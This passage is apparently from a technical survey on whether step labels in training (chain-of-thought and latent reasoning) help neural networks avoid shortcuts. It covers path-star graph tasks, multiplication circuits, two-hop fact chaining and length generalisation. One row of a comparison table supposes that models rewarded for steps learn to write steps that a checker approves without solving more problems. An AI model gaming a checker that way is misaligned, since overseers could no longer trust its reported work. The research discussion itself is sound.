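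The measure of success is also generous, because it counts any run that reached 100% at some point. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 largest networks reached 100% at a cue strength of 90%, but 15 of those later fell back to the shortcut. Knowing when to stop training would have required test data in which the cue fails. Step labels would be easy to make for this task, since each label only has to record whether the running sum is odd or even. Training the same networks with these labels would show whether they help the one-layer networks that got stuck relying on the cue.

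## The view that step labels bring shortcuts of their own

A network can also learn a shortcut from the step labels. If each step is easy to guess from the correct one before it, a language model trained with teacher forcing can get nearly all the steps right without learning to solve the problem. That shortcut fails when the model has to produce the steps itself.

### A graph with five arms

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task in which this happens. It uses a path-star graph, which has one start node with several separate arms leading out from it. The model receives the edges in random order, along with the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the start to the goal. The task is easy to solve backwards because only one edge leads into each node, so a solver can trace the arm from the goal back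 to the start and then reverse it.

Suppose five arms of four nodes each leave node 10. One arm runs through 21, 32, 43 and 54, and another through 25, 36, 47 and 58. If the goal is 54, the correct path is 10, 21, 32, 43, 54. Under teacher forcing, the model is given 10 and 21 when it predicts 32, so it only needs to find the edge that starts at 21. The same lookup gives 43 and 54. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

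The lookup doesn't work for node 21, because five edges leave node 10. A model that has learned only the lookup has to guess there, and it is right one time in five. Its average accuracy over the four nodes after the start is still $(0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 80\%$ as long as it is given the correct earlier nodes. When it generates the path on its own, a wrong first node takes it down the wrong arm, so the complete path is right only 20% of the time. If it starts with 25, for example, it continues with 36, 47 and 58, and ends at the wrong node.

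Chen and colleagues' theorem on step checks assumes that a shortcut cannot produce valid steps, but this assumption fails in the path-star graph. Every move on the wrong path from 25 to 58 follows a real edge, so a checker that looked only for real edges would approve the whole path.

### Results and remedies

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs: a small transformer, the larger pre-trained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which uses recurrence instead of attention. They tested the models on new graphs of the same shape, so any failure was in-distribution. The table shows how often the models wrote the whole path correctly on graphs with five arms.

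| Training method | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path from start to goal | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Path from goal to start | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Correct earlier nodes hidden | 0.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

With ordinary training, all three models did no better than guessing an arm. To check that the models were using the lookup, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first node. The models then followed that arm correctly to its end at least 99.5% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) replicates the failure and reports that the model memorises the first node for each training graph, and on a new graph picks one of the start node's neighbours at random.

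Reversing the path removes the difficulty because the model can begin at the goal and look up one edge at a time. Hiding the correct earlier nodes, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call teacherless training, forces the model to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked for GPT-2 Large with up to ten arms, but not with twenty arms or paths of twenty nodes. In most cases the smaller models couldn't fit the training data. When GPT-2 Large succeeded, it learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it was working backwards.

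Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a model can't learn the first node from that node's own label because it has to chain several operations correctly before its answer improves at all. If it had ten candidate operations for each of four steps, it might have to search $10^4 = 10{,}000$ combinations. But they acknowledge that a learner restricted to using the same operation at every step would have only ten candidates to try. The same operation would work at every step here, so the size of the search does not by itself explain the failure.

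They also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, and it was right 18.9% of the time. Labels on the later nodes, which made up most of the training signal, therefore neither helped nor hindered learning the first node.

### The dispute over the cause

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure in small models, then varied other parts of the set-up. Ordinary language models are "decoder-only", meaning that each token can draw only on earlier tokens. If an edge appears in the list before the one it connects to, the model can combine the two only when it reaches the second. Frydenlund found that a transformer without this restriction could learn the task. In a larger version, it succeeded in 10 or 11 of 11 runs for every number of arms from two to five. Its training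 data included the same graphs with different goals, which discouraged it from memorising accidental links between a graph and its goal.

That model was also trained with some of the correct path hidden, so its success does not rule out ordinary teacher forcing as a cause of failure. An encoder–decoder model is a better test because it reads the graph without the restriction but still writes the path one node at a time under ordinary teacher forcing. On graphs with three arms, it learned the task in up to 5 of 11 runs, so teacher forcing makes the task hard but not impossible.

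In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) describes an apparent success that turned out to be another shortcut. A decoder-only model solved the task in every run when Frydenlund kept the edges of each arm together and in order, and put the goal before the graph. But he points out that the first node is then always a fixed distance from the end of its arm, so a model can find the goal and count back without following any edges.

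The later paper also reports several ways for decoder-only models to learn the task with shuffled edges. In one, the training goal can be any node on an arm, not only the last. If the goal is 32, the model needs to trace back just one edge to find 21, and such easy cases help it learn longer ones. Training on arms of different lengths has a similar effect. Both methods leave the lookup available, so a model can learn the task even when nothing prevents the cheat. Frydenlund concludes that the model needs training signals for smaller parts of the problem. The ordinary set-up gives the model so much of the path that the later nodes no longer provide these signals, a flaw the paper calls "supervision adulteration".

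In another experiment, Frydenlund had models first list the first and last node of each arm as a pair. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could pick out the first nodes but could not match them with the right last nodes, although following an arm involves no choice. Frydenlund takes this to mean that the hard part is reconstructing the arm from its edges, not planning. However, the list left out the nodes in between, so the models still had to trace several steps without labels.

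Huang, Zhou and colleagues also found that the cheat is only part of the explanation in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026). They trained models to predict several tokens ahead, but tested them using only the next-token prediction. At node 10, for example, a model trained to predict two tokens must predict both 21 and 32, and it can't look up 32 because it hasn't yet seen 21. With two arms and 500,000 training examples, accuracy rose from 50% to 100%.

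They then used binary trees, in which every node before the last has two outgoing edges, so no step can be found with a single lookup. Ordinary training now improved with more data and larger models, which suggests that the cheat had been holding it back. Predicting several tokens still worked better in most settings, so it must help in some other way too. On a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% when predicting seven tokens, but on the number game Countdown it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several training objectives of this kind made next-token prediction significantly worse.

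These results rule out the strong claim that teacher forcing makes the task unlearnable. They are compatible with the narrower claim that a model learns almost nothing about the first choice from labels on the later nodes unless the training data or targets also cover parts of the backward trace. None of Frydenlund's methods scaled well to more or longer arms, and the paper does not explain why a model needs those parts of the trace.

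It is also unclear how often this problem arises outside path-star graphs. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) argues that it affects simpler tasks too, such as naming two siblings and then their parent. The natural method is to choose the parent first, but a model can instead learn to predict the second sibling from the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that a model learned three-digit addition from fewer examples when they hid the correct earlier digits. They suspect that teacher forcing also makes models worse at plotting stories, but did not test this.

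### Are the nodes steps or the answer?

The path-star result counts against step supervision only if the nodes are intermediate steps, and there is a good case that they are the answer. The task asks for the whole path, and finding the first node requires tracing the path back from the goal, which the training text does not show. Bachmann and Nagarajan see no conflict with earlier proofs that written steps make hard tasks learnable, because in those proofs the steps come before the token that depends on them. On this reading, the models failed under outcome supervision with a long answer. Training them to write the path from the goal to the start worked, and it counts as step supervision because it supplies the missing steps.

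But the path also looks like an ordinary worked solution, a series of correct moves that are each scored by the training loss. Many real solutions have the same form. For example, a proof in analysis may begin "let δ = ε/3" because its author worked backwards from the last line to find that value. A model trained on such proofs gets a label for every written step but none for the work that produced the first one.

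Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, tested the effect of order directly. Without changing the architecture, they copied a stretch of later nodes in some training texts and inserted it before the first choice, so that a model might write 43 before it had to choose 21. With five arms, accuracy rose from 20% to 100%, even when the model wrote the path in the usual order during the test. With two arms and paths of ten nodes, accuracy stayed near 50% in the usual order, but reached 91% when the model could write later nodes first. The inserted nodes were already in the answer, so they added no new information about the graph.

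Whether looking up edges is a shortcut depends on what the question requires, and asking the question in the other direction can make it the right method. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* uses a graph made of two separate chains. The model gets a starting node and has to name the last node of that node's chain, which it can do by looking up one edge after another. The paper's reward depends only on the final node.

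Training texts can also include the search itself. In depth-first search, a solver follows one branch until it reaches a dead end, then goes back and tries another. The first move requires no foresight, because the solver can start with any branch. In the five-arm graph, a solver that tries the arms in random order explores two wrong ones on average before the right one. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that two-layer transformers can learn this procedure from written traces and carry it out on unseen graphs. The proof assumes idealised training on carefully chosen data. The method may not scale in practice, since Frydenlund reports that transformers given such traces by Saparov and colleagues still struggled on larger graphs.

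The order and content of step labels therefore matter as much as their correctness. Labels can teach a model how to make a choice if the steps that determine the choice come before it. Labels for steps that follow from the choice mostly teach the model to carry it out.

### Do models copy the form of their training steps?

Zhao and colleagues argue more broadly that models trained on written steps learn to reproduce the kinds of solution in their training data, and that the models' reasoning loses coherence on anything else. They trained models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy so that they could control exactly what the models had seen. Their experiments used tasks such as shifting letters and rotating strings.

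The models got the whole written solution right every time on familiar pairs of operations, but almost never on a new pair. They also scored 0% on tests that included an operation missing from the training data. This is weak evidence about reasoning, since the models had no way to learn what that operation does.

The failure on new pairs is more informative. The models that failed to rotate a string twice had only seen a first rotation followed by a letter shift, so they could predict the second operation from the first step instead of reading it from the question. The models seem to have relied on this spurious correlation between steps as a shortcut, even though every step label was correct.

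The models learned the missing pair quickly once it made up about 0.015% of their training data. Zhao and colleagues see this as further evidence that the models depend on patterns similar to those in training. Alternatively, the models may already have been able to perform both operations and needed only a few exceptions to break the link between them.

Zhao and colleagues also support their view with a theoretical bound:

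$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on test problems, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The bound is meant to hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. The distance $\Delta$ between the training and test distributions runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. When the test problems use a new pair of operations, none of them can occur in training, so $\Delta = 1$. The bound then allows a loss of $2B$, but no loss can exceed $B$, so the bound cannot explain why the models failed.

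A model can succeed even when the distributions do not overlap. Liang and colleagues trained a model only on single operations, and it solved most three-step problems, probably because single-step examples do not link one operation to the next and so gave it no pattern of pairs to copy. The model had also learned from a large amount of ordinary text first, but this is probably not the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and saw trends similar to those in their small models.

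Goedecke's blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to show anything about reasoning. This is largely answered by the current version of the study, which covers models trained from scratch with up to 3 billion parameters as well as the larger pre-trained ones. Goedecke also argues that applying a given list of operations is computation, not reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or notice that it has made a mistake. This is a fair objection to broad conclusions about reasoning models, but it does not explain why models fail at such a simple task. A third objection, that people also reason badly outside their field, may be true but has no bearing on whether step labels help a network.

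For that question, the study's main weakness is that it doesn't compare its models with models trained only on answers. It shows that models trained on steps can fail badly on new combinations, but not whether they would have done better or worse without the steps. Liang and colleagues did make this comparison, and the model with written steps did far better.

### Where the three views predict different results

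The three views can all be partly right. Step labels might rule out one shortcut and introduce another, and a suitable architecture might make both less likely. But taken separately, the views lead to different predictions on five testable points.

| Point | If step labels rule out shortcuts | If architecture and computation matter more | If step labels bring their own shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
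| Internal structure | Networks trained on steps form the correct intermediate values and use them to produce the answer | Networks with a suitable architecture form usable values without step labels | The correct values may be present, but the answer does not depend on them |
| Longer problems | Step labels help even when architecture and computation are the same | Most of the gain disappears when architecture and computation are the same | The gain lasts only while the steps look like those in training |
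| Noise | Correct step labels make networks more robust, and wrong labels remove the benefit | Meaningless traces of the same length help about as much as correct ones | Networks continue from wrong steps without noticing, and fail when the format changes |
| Real-world cues | Networks trained on labelled concepts rely less on backgrounds and other accidental cues | Concept labels help little unless the architecture also blocks the cue | The cue reaches the answer through the predicted concepts, a problem called concept leakage |
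| Rewards for steps | Rewarding correct steps generalises better than rewarding answers, especially where a shortcut often gives the right answer | Rewarding answers works as well if the model can compute for long enough | Models learn to write steps that the checker approves, without solving more problems |

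## Do step labels produce structured internal representations?

A network trained on step labels may compute its answer from the intermediate values, or it may learn the values and the answer as two separate tasks. Both kinds of network can do equally well on familiar problems, so researchers have to look at the hidden states to tell them apart.

### Decodable values and used values

The most common tool is a linear probe. Researchers record a network's hidden state $h$ on many inputs and fit a weight vector $w$ so that $w \cdot h$ predicts an intermediate value, such as a running total. If the prediction also works on new inputs, the value is decodable. When the value is a word or other token, researchers often use the logit lens instead, which applies the network's output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer to see which token scores highest.

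A network does not necessarily use a value that a probe can decode from its hidden state. Suppose the hidden state stores two inputs, $h = (x_1, x_2)$, and the answer depends only on $x_1$. A probe with weights $(1, 1)$ predicts the sum $x_1 + x_2$ perfectly, although the network never added the inputs. The looped transformers of Liang, Jin and Pan lost the ability to use an early entity even though it was still decodable.

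Causal patching tests whether a network uses a value. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy one hidden state from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. Suppose two word problems ask whether the final number of passengers is even or odd, and the first ends with 12 passengers and the second with 31. If the copied state changes the first answer from "even" to "odd", something in that state affects the answer. A hidden state carries many values, so the test is most informative when the two inputs differ in only one of them.

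Attention patterns show which earlier positions a transformer may have drawn information from, but not what it did with that information.

### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Bai and colleagues used linear probes and attention patterns, among other methods, to find out why transformers struggle with long multiplication. They trained two-layer transformers from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, writing every number with its last digit first.

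A model trained on answers alone got about 81% of digits right but less than 1% of whole products, since a typical answer had one or two wrong digits out of eight. A 12-layer model did no better. A second model started with the full working in its training text, which for 12 × 34 gives the partial products 48 and 360 and their sum, 408. The researchers removed eight more tokens of working in each pass through the data, until only the question and answer were left. This model got every test product right. A third model saw only questions and answers but had the extra readout on its hidden states described earlier. It got 99% right.

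All three went straight from question to answer, so the step labels made the difference without any additional computation during the test. Few comparisons of written steps can show this.

The readout had to predict a running sum. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0. For output digit $c_k$,

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat{c}_k / 10 \rfloor,$$

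where $r_k$ is the carry and $r_{-1} = 0$. For 47 × 86, the calculation runs as follows.

| Place $k$ | Products | Carry in | Running sum $\hat{c}_k$ | Digit $c_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | – | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The result is 4,042. Each running sum contains everything that later digits need from earlier ones. Bai and colleagues used the running sums, which are correct intermediate values, as training targets for the third model. That makes the sums step labels, even though the researchers say the model learned without supervision from a chain of thought.

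The middle digits are hard to learn. In a four-digit multiplication, $c_0$ depends on one product of digits, while $c_3$ depends on ten. The model trained on answers learned $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_7$ first, then $c_2$, and never learned $c_3$ to $c_6$. The leading digit, $c_7$, is probably easy because the first digits of the two numbers largely determine it. The model with the readout also learned the outer digits first, but it then learned the inner ones, ending with $c_5$.

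Linear probes recovered the running sum from the hidden states much more accurately in the model trained with gradually removed steps than in the one trained only on answers. The researchers also changed one digit of the question at a time and measured the effect on each output digit. In the model trained with steps, early digits affected the middle of the product, as multiplication requires, but in the answer-only model they did not.

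Attention patterns suggest how the successful model brings the right digits together. The hundreds digit depends on the products $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, plus a carry. When the model reads $b_2$, one first-layer attention head attends to $a_1$ and $b_1$, and another to $a_0$ and $b_2$. When the model later writes the hundreds digit, second-layer heads attend to the $b_2$ position and a few others that hold the remaining pairs. Bai and colleagues call this an attention tree, with the output digit at the root and pairs of digits at the leaves. A head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted sum of their vectors. This sum identifies the pair, but later parts of the network must still multiply the digits.

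The third model formed a similar tree, but also had a head that attended to all the necessary digits at once. Two kinds of step label thus led to similar but not identical structures.

The model trained with gradually removed steps also represented digits by a Fourier code, a set of waves with different periods:

$$\Phi(n) = \left(1,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{5},\ (-1)^n\right).$$

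The last term separates even digits from odd ones. The two terms before it arrange the digits around a pentagon, with $n$ and $n+5$ at the same corner. Plotted in three dimensions, the digits form a prism with the even ones on one pentagonal face and the odd ones on the other. This code suits arithmetic because adding 10 to $n$ changes neither the code nor the last digit. The answer-only model showed no obvious pattern of this kind.

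These six functions explain 99% of the variation across digits in the final hidden state and 84% in the vectors that represent the input digits. They would explain about 56% even if the values were random, because five of the functions vary across digits and ten values have only nine independent differences. The 99% is therefore strong evidence for the code, and the 84% is weaker evidence. The paper also reports a perfect fit with more frequencies, but that is not evidence for the code, because ten independent functions can fit any ten numbers.

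The 1,000 test problems were new but, like the training problems, used four-digit numbers. The study shows that step labels can make a task learnable and produce an interpretable structure, but it does not show that the structure works on longer numbers. Other training methods may also make the task learnable. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) cites work by Qiu and colleagues that raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% with changes such as a deeper network, balanced sampling and starting with shorter problems.

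### Does the difficulty come from the layout?

Bai and colleagues conclude that transformers trained in the ordinary way do not learn the long-range dependencies that multiplication requires. Wei replies that these dependencies come from writing two numbers as a single line of digits and having a network process the whole line at once, not from multiplication itself.

He instead lays out two binary numbers on a grid, with the product $a_i b_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. At each step, every value outside the first column moves one row down and one column to the left. In the first column, any value of 2 or more leaves its remainder after division by 2 in place and passes a carry to the row below. For 3 × 3, the first column starts as 1, 1, 0, 0 and becomes 1, 2, 1, 0, then 1, 0, 2, 0, then 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9 in binary. Each cell's new value depends only on that cell and its neighbours.

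Wei trained a 321-parameter convolutional network to predict the next state of the grid, using random intermediate states from problems with 2 to 6 bits. Applied repeatedly, the network multiplied every tested pair of numbers correctly, up to 4,096 bits. This is strong evidence that the layout creates the dependency, though the grid also makes the task easier. It already contains every partial product, so the network only has to add them, and an extra input channel marks each value as odd or even.

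The result does not count against step labels, because the network trained on them. Its target was always the correct next state, and Wei did not train a version on final products. But the study does show that correct single steps guarantee little. Five other networks, including three transformers, had the same grid and labels, and all failed on longer numbers. According to the paper, all five predicted single steps perfectly. That cannot be true of the one that processes each cell separately, since a cell's next value depends on its neighbours. It is plausible for the other four, which could take one correct step on a small grid but not repeat it reliably on a larger one.

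### Chaining two facts

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, tested models on out-of-distribution problems and examined their hidden states. The models learned made-up facts, each linking two entities by a relation, and had to combine two of them. An example with real facts would be combining "Lima is the capital of Peru" and "Peru contains the Andes" to work out which natural feature is in the country whose capital is Lima. Peru is called the bridge entity because it connects the two facts.

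The dataset had 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 relations, giving 40,000 single facts, all of which were in the training data. The researchers built two-hop training problems from only 95% of these facts. The in-distribution test used new combinations of the same 95%. The out-of-distribution test combined facts from the remaining 5%, which the models had learned individually but never had to combine during training.

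The second test is better understood as testing familiar relations on facts that the model has never combined. Yao and colleagues also describe its relation pairs as new, but they report splitting the data by fact, not by relation. If the split was random, nearly all of the 40,000 possible relation pairs would have appeared in training, because the main experiment used about 274,000 two-hop training problems, or almost seven per pair on average.

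An eight-layer transformer trained to give only the final entity eventually solved the in-distribution problems, long after it had fitted the training data. It never solved the out-of-distribution ones, even after millions of training steps. When the model had to write the bridge entity before the final one, it was nearly perfect on the in-distribution test after about 4,000 steps and improved greatly on the out-of-distribution test. A two-layer version trained the same way for 20,000 steps scored 100.0% in distribution and 99.4% out of distribution.

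Using the logit lens, the researchers found the bridge entity at layer 5 in the answer-only model. In the model trained with steps, they found it at layer 3 on in-distribution problems and at layer 5 on out-of-distribution ones. They suggest that when the bridge appears early, more layers are left for the second fact. This probably doesn't explain the better results, because two layers were enough and the model starts again from its first layer after writing the bridge down. It therefore has its full depth available for the second fact, whichever layer the bridge first appeared in.

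Causal patching showed that once the model had written the bridge, its answer depended on the bridge and the second relation, and no longer on the first entity or the first relation. The model was therefore using its written step rather than working out the answer separately.

The answer-only model also had a structured circuit on the in-distribution problems. It found the bridge in its lower layers and the final entity in its upper ones, but it failed out of distribution. This is probably because a model answering in one pass must look up the second fact in its upper layers, where facts it has only recalled on their own may not be available. Writing the bridge reduces the second lookup to recalling a single fact, which the model can already do. Consistent with this, Yao and colleagues ran the layers of a step-trained model twice, with a blank in place of the written bridge, and could still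 read the correct final entity from the last layer. Reusing the same layers may matter more than writing the bridge as text.

The circuit also did not extend to longer chains. A model trained on two-hop problems could not directly solve three-hop ones, but it succeeded when the researchers split each into two overlapping two-hop problems. With three-hop problems in the training data, it scored above 90% on both tests and developed a third stage.

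Yao and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, but it doesn't show that steps help. Their error bound for answer-only training contains the divergence $D(P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X))$, a measure of how much the answers $Y$ to a question $X$ differ between the test and training data. For training with steps $C$, they replace it with

$$D(P_{\text{test}}(C \mid X)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(C \mid X)) + \mathbb{E}_{C}\big[D(P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid X, C)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X, C))\big].$$

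This sum is always at least as large as the term it replaces, so the bound with steps cannot be tighter than the bound without them. The case for steps therefore depends on the experiments.

### Steps that never become text

A language model can also reason in hidden states without writing its steps. In Coconut, a method by Hao and colleagues, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. These hidden states, called latents, have no obvious correct value. Training starts with written solutions and gradually replaces the written steps with latents, while still scoring the remaining text.

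In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that this training can collapse. When they increased the number of latents from three to five, accuracy on school maths problems fell as low as 12.5%. The latents in failed models had become almost identical. They still encoded numbers but hardly any operators, so a latent might hold 12 and 3 without indicating whether to add or multiply them.

Their remedy, SIM-CoT, adds a second network during training that must write out the $k$-th step of the solution from the $k$-th latent alone. The loss is

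$$L = \lambda_{\text{lm}} L_{\text{answer}} - \lambda_{\text{step}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(s_k \mid z_k),$$

where $z_k$ is a latent and $s_k$ the text of the matching step. The researchers discard the second network after training, so the model does no additional computation in use. With these labels, training remained stable with as many as eight steps, each represented by two latent vectors.

But labelling each latent may not be enough by itself. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) separated the parts of such training in GPT-2, a small language model.

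| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only, no latents | 18.7% |
| Latents, answers only | 18.3% |
| Latents, answers, and reconstruction of each step | 18.2% |
| Latents that gradually replace written steps | 31.2% |
| The same, plus reconstruction of each step | 39.1% |
| Written steps | 43.1% |

Reconstruction helped only when the model also learned to continue the written solution from its latents. The order and timing of training also mattered. The result fell from 31.2% to 24.7% when training did not reset the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) at each new stage. Forcing each latent to match the average vector of the words in its step gave only 23.2%, so step labels can do harm when the target is poorly chosen.

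Chen and colleagues then trained a common probe to recover the written steps from each model's latents. Models whose steps were easier to recover were more accurate, and they concluded that the information in the latents strictly limits accuracy. The evidence is a correlation across a handful of training methods. It is also partly circular, because the best latent model had been trained on the same reconstruction task that the probe measures.

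### Models that bypass their latents

Interventions can show whether an answer depends on the latents. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped latents between different multiple-choice questions in four Coconut models, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percentage points. When they swapped written steps in models that reason in text, accuracy fell from 63–75% to 24–43%.

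This suggests that the Coconut models hardly used their latents, but the test was not demanding. The models had learned to use latents on logic puzzles but were tested on MMLU, a broad exam on which recalling a fact is often enough. A written solution to another question may also name a wrong option, so some of the drop with written steps could come from copying that option.

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, added random noise to a latent just before the answer. They tested methods including CODI, which trains a model's final latent state to match that of a model that has written out the solution, and a version of CODI with SIM-CoT's step labels. Comparing these two isolates the effect of the labels. The table shows accuracy before and after adding noise, on school maths (GSM8K) and on logic puzzles with two possible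 answers (ProsQA).

| Model and task | CODI | CODI with step labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, maths | 55.6% → 27.5% | 56.0% → 10.1% |
| GPT-2, maths | 43.6% → 8.9% | 42.2% → 7.1% |
| Llama 1B, logic | 100.0% → 99.6% | 100.0% → 97.6% |
| GPT-2, logic | 80.8% → 80.8% | 80.6% → 75.6% |

Step labels made the Llama model depend much more on its latents in maths, but had little effect on GPT-2. On logic puzzles, damaging a latent rarely affected either model's answer, even with step labels. The loss required each latent to contain a readable step, but did not require the answer to depend on it.

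The accuracy that remains after adding noise is more informative than the accuracy lost, because the noise was about 100 times as large as the latents and could have disrupted the model in other ways. When the researchers added it to a written step, accuracy on the logic puzzles fell to 0.4% or less, although guessing would give about 50%. The model must have stopped producing valid answers, so the drop is weak evidence of how it normally uses its steps.

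Cui and colleagues describe answers that bypass the latents as shortcuts. Some may be, but a model can also solve an easy problem correctly in its ordinary layers, without the latents. Adding noise does not distinguish these two cases.

They also argue that stronger supervision prevents a model from keeping several possible solutions open, but their cleanest comparison does not support this. Adding step labels to CODI raised the average number of different answers in 100 samples per problem from 13.0 to 13.6 for GPT-2 and from 6.4 to 7.5 for Llama.

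### Does structure make networks more robust?

If step labels help by giving a network a more general internal procedure, they should help at least as much on unfamiliar problems as on familiar ones. Wei and colleagues' SIM-CoT results allow a rough check. Each cell shows accuracy first without and then with step labels on the latents.

| Model and method | Familiar problems | Three out-of-distribution sets |
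|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 36.6% → 44.8% | 42.6% → 46.9% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.0% → 42.6% | 48.0% → 48.3% |
| Llama 1B, Coconut | 33.2% → 42.2% | 38.0% → 47.0% |
| Llama 1B, CODI | 52.7% → 56.1% | 55.8% → 56.8% |
| Llama 3B, CODI | 60.8% → 62.3% | 62.1% → 62.8% |
| Llama 8B, CODI | 61.1% → 64.1% | 64.4% → 65.2% |

The out-of-distribution gain is smaller than the gain on familiar problems in five of the six cases and equal in the sixth. One of the three sets is so easy that several models score above 95% on it, which leaves little room for improvement. On the hardest set, which replaces the numbers in familiar problems with much larger ones, no gain exceeds 2.3 percentage points. The labels improved latent reasoning overall, but there is no sign that they gave it any extra help on unfamiliar problems.

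The two-hop experiment gives stronger support, because the model with steps succeeded where the answer-only model failed, and causal patching showed that it used the bridge. But writing the bridge also gave the model a second pass through its layers, so its success may be due as much to the extra computation as to the structure. A structured circuit is also not sufficient, since the answer-only model found the bridge internally and still failed.

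Testing whether structure causes robustness would require changing the structure while keeping the labels and the amount of computation the same. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's breadth-first search networks come closest to such a test. The behaviour of their hidden states affected robustness, but the improvement came from removing an unnecessary input, not from the step labels.

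## Does the benefit last on longer problems?

Early results were discouraging. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning transformers on scratchpads was not enough for them to solve longer problems than those in training. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues list that study and eight later ones, on tasks from logic to planning, in which accuracy fell sharply as problems got longer. Researchers have since studied what else a network needs besides step labels, and which kinds of problem the labels help with.

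### Arithmetic on graphs

*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies on one task. Each problem is a list of equations. Some set a variable to a number from 0 to 22, and the others compute a variable from earlier ones by adding, subtracting or multiplying and keeping the remainder after division by 23. For example, if $x_{88} = 6$ and $x_{115} = 14$, then $x_{88} \times x_{115} = 84$, which leaves a remainder of 15. The variables are the nodes of a graph, and a node's depth is the number of levels of equations needed to reach it. The network must give the value of every node, and one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. Training graphs had up to 32 nodes and test graphs up to 128.

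Transformers that had to output all the values at once solved only small graphs, even within the training range. Transformers that wrote out each equation, filled in the known values and computed the result were nearly perfect up to 32 nodes. The best still did well at 40 nodes, but none worked reliably beyond that. Some of these models still copied the right equations into longer solutions but got the values wrong, so arithmetic seems to have caused more of the errors than copying did.

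There may also be a more trivial cause. Altabaa and colleagues describe drawing each graph's variable names at random from a list of 128, but the written solution they print as a training example has 32 variables, named exactly $x_0$ to $x_{31}$. A random draw is very unlikely to produce that set. If all the training graphs for these models used only those names, larger test graphs would contain tokens the models had never seen. However, the models succeeded at 40 nodes, which suggests that they had seen other names in training.

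The next design supervised hidden states instead of text. It used a looped transformer, in which the number of repetitions $T$ grew with the depth of the graph. After each repetition, a linear readout $W$ predicts the values of the nodes, and the loss is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\{\text{depth}(x_i) \le t\}\; \ell\big(W E_i^{(t)},\, v_i\big).$$

Here $E_i^{(t)}$ is the hidden state for node $x_i$ after $t$ repetitions, $v_i$ is the node's correct value, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, a standard loss for choosing among categories. The factor $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Nodes with given values therefore count toward the loss from the first repetition, nodes computed directly from them count from the second, and so on. This pushes the network to solve the graph one level at a time.

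The network trained this way handled larger graphs than the models that wrote their steps, but its accuracy fell as the graphs grew. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up in the hidden states. To prevent this, they had the network convert every hidden state into four discrete items (the kind of token, the variable's name, the operation and the value) after each repetition and start the next repetition from those. Like rounding, this removes small deviations. They also replaced some values with wrong ones during training, so that the network learned to recompute them. With both additions, the network was nearly perfect at every size up to 128 nodes.

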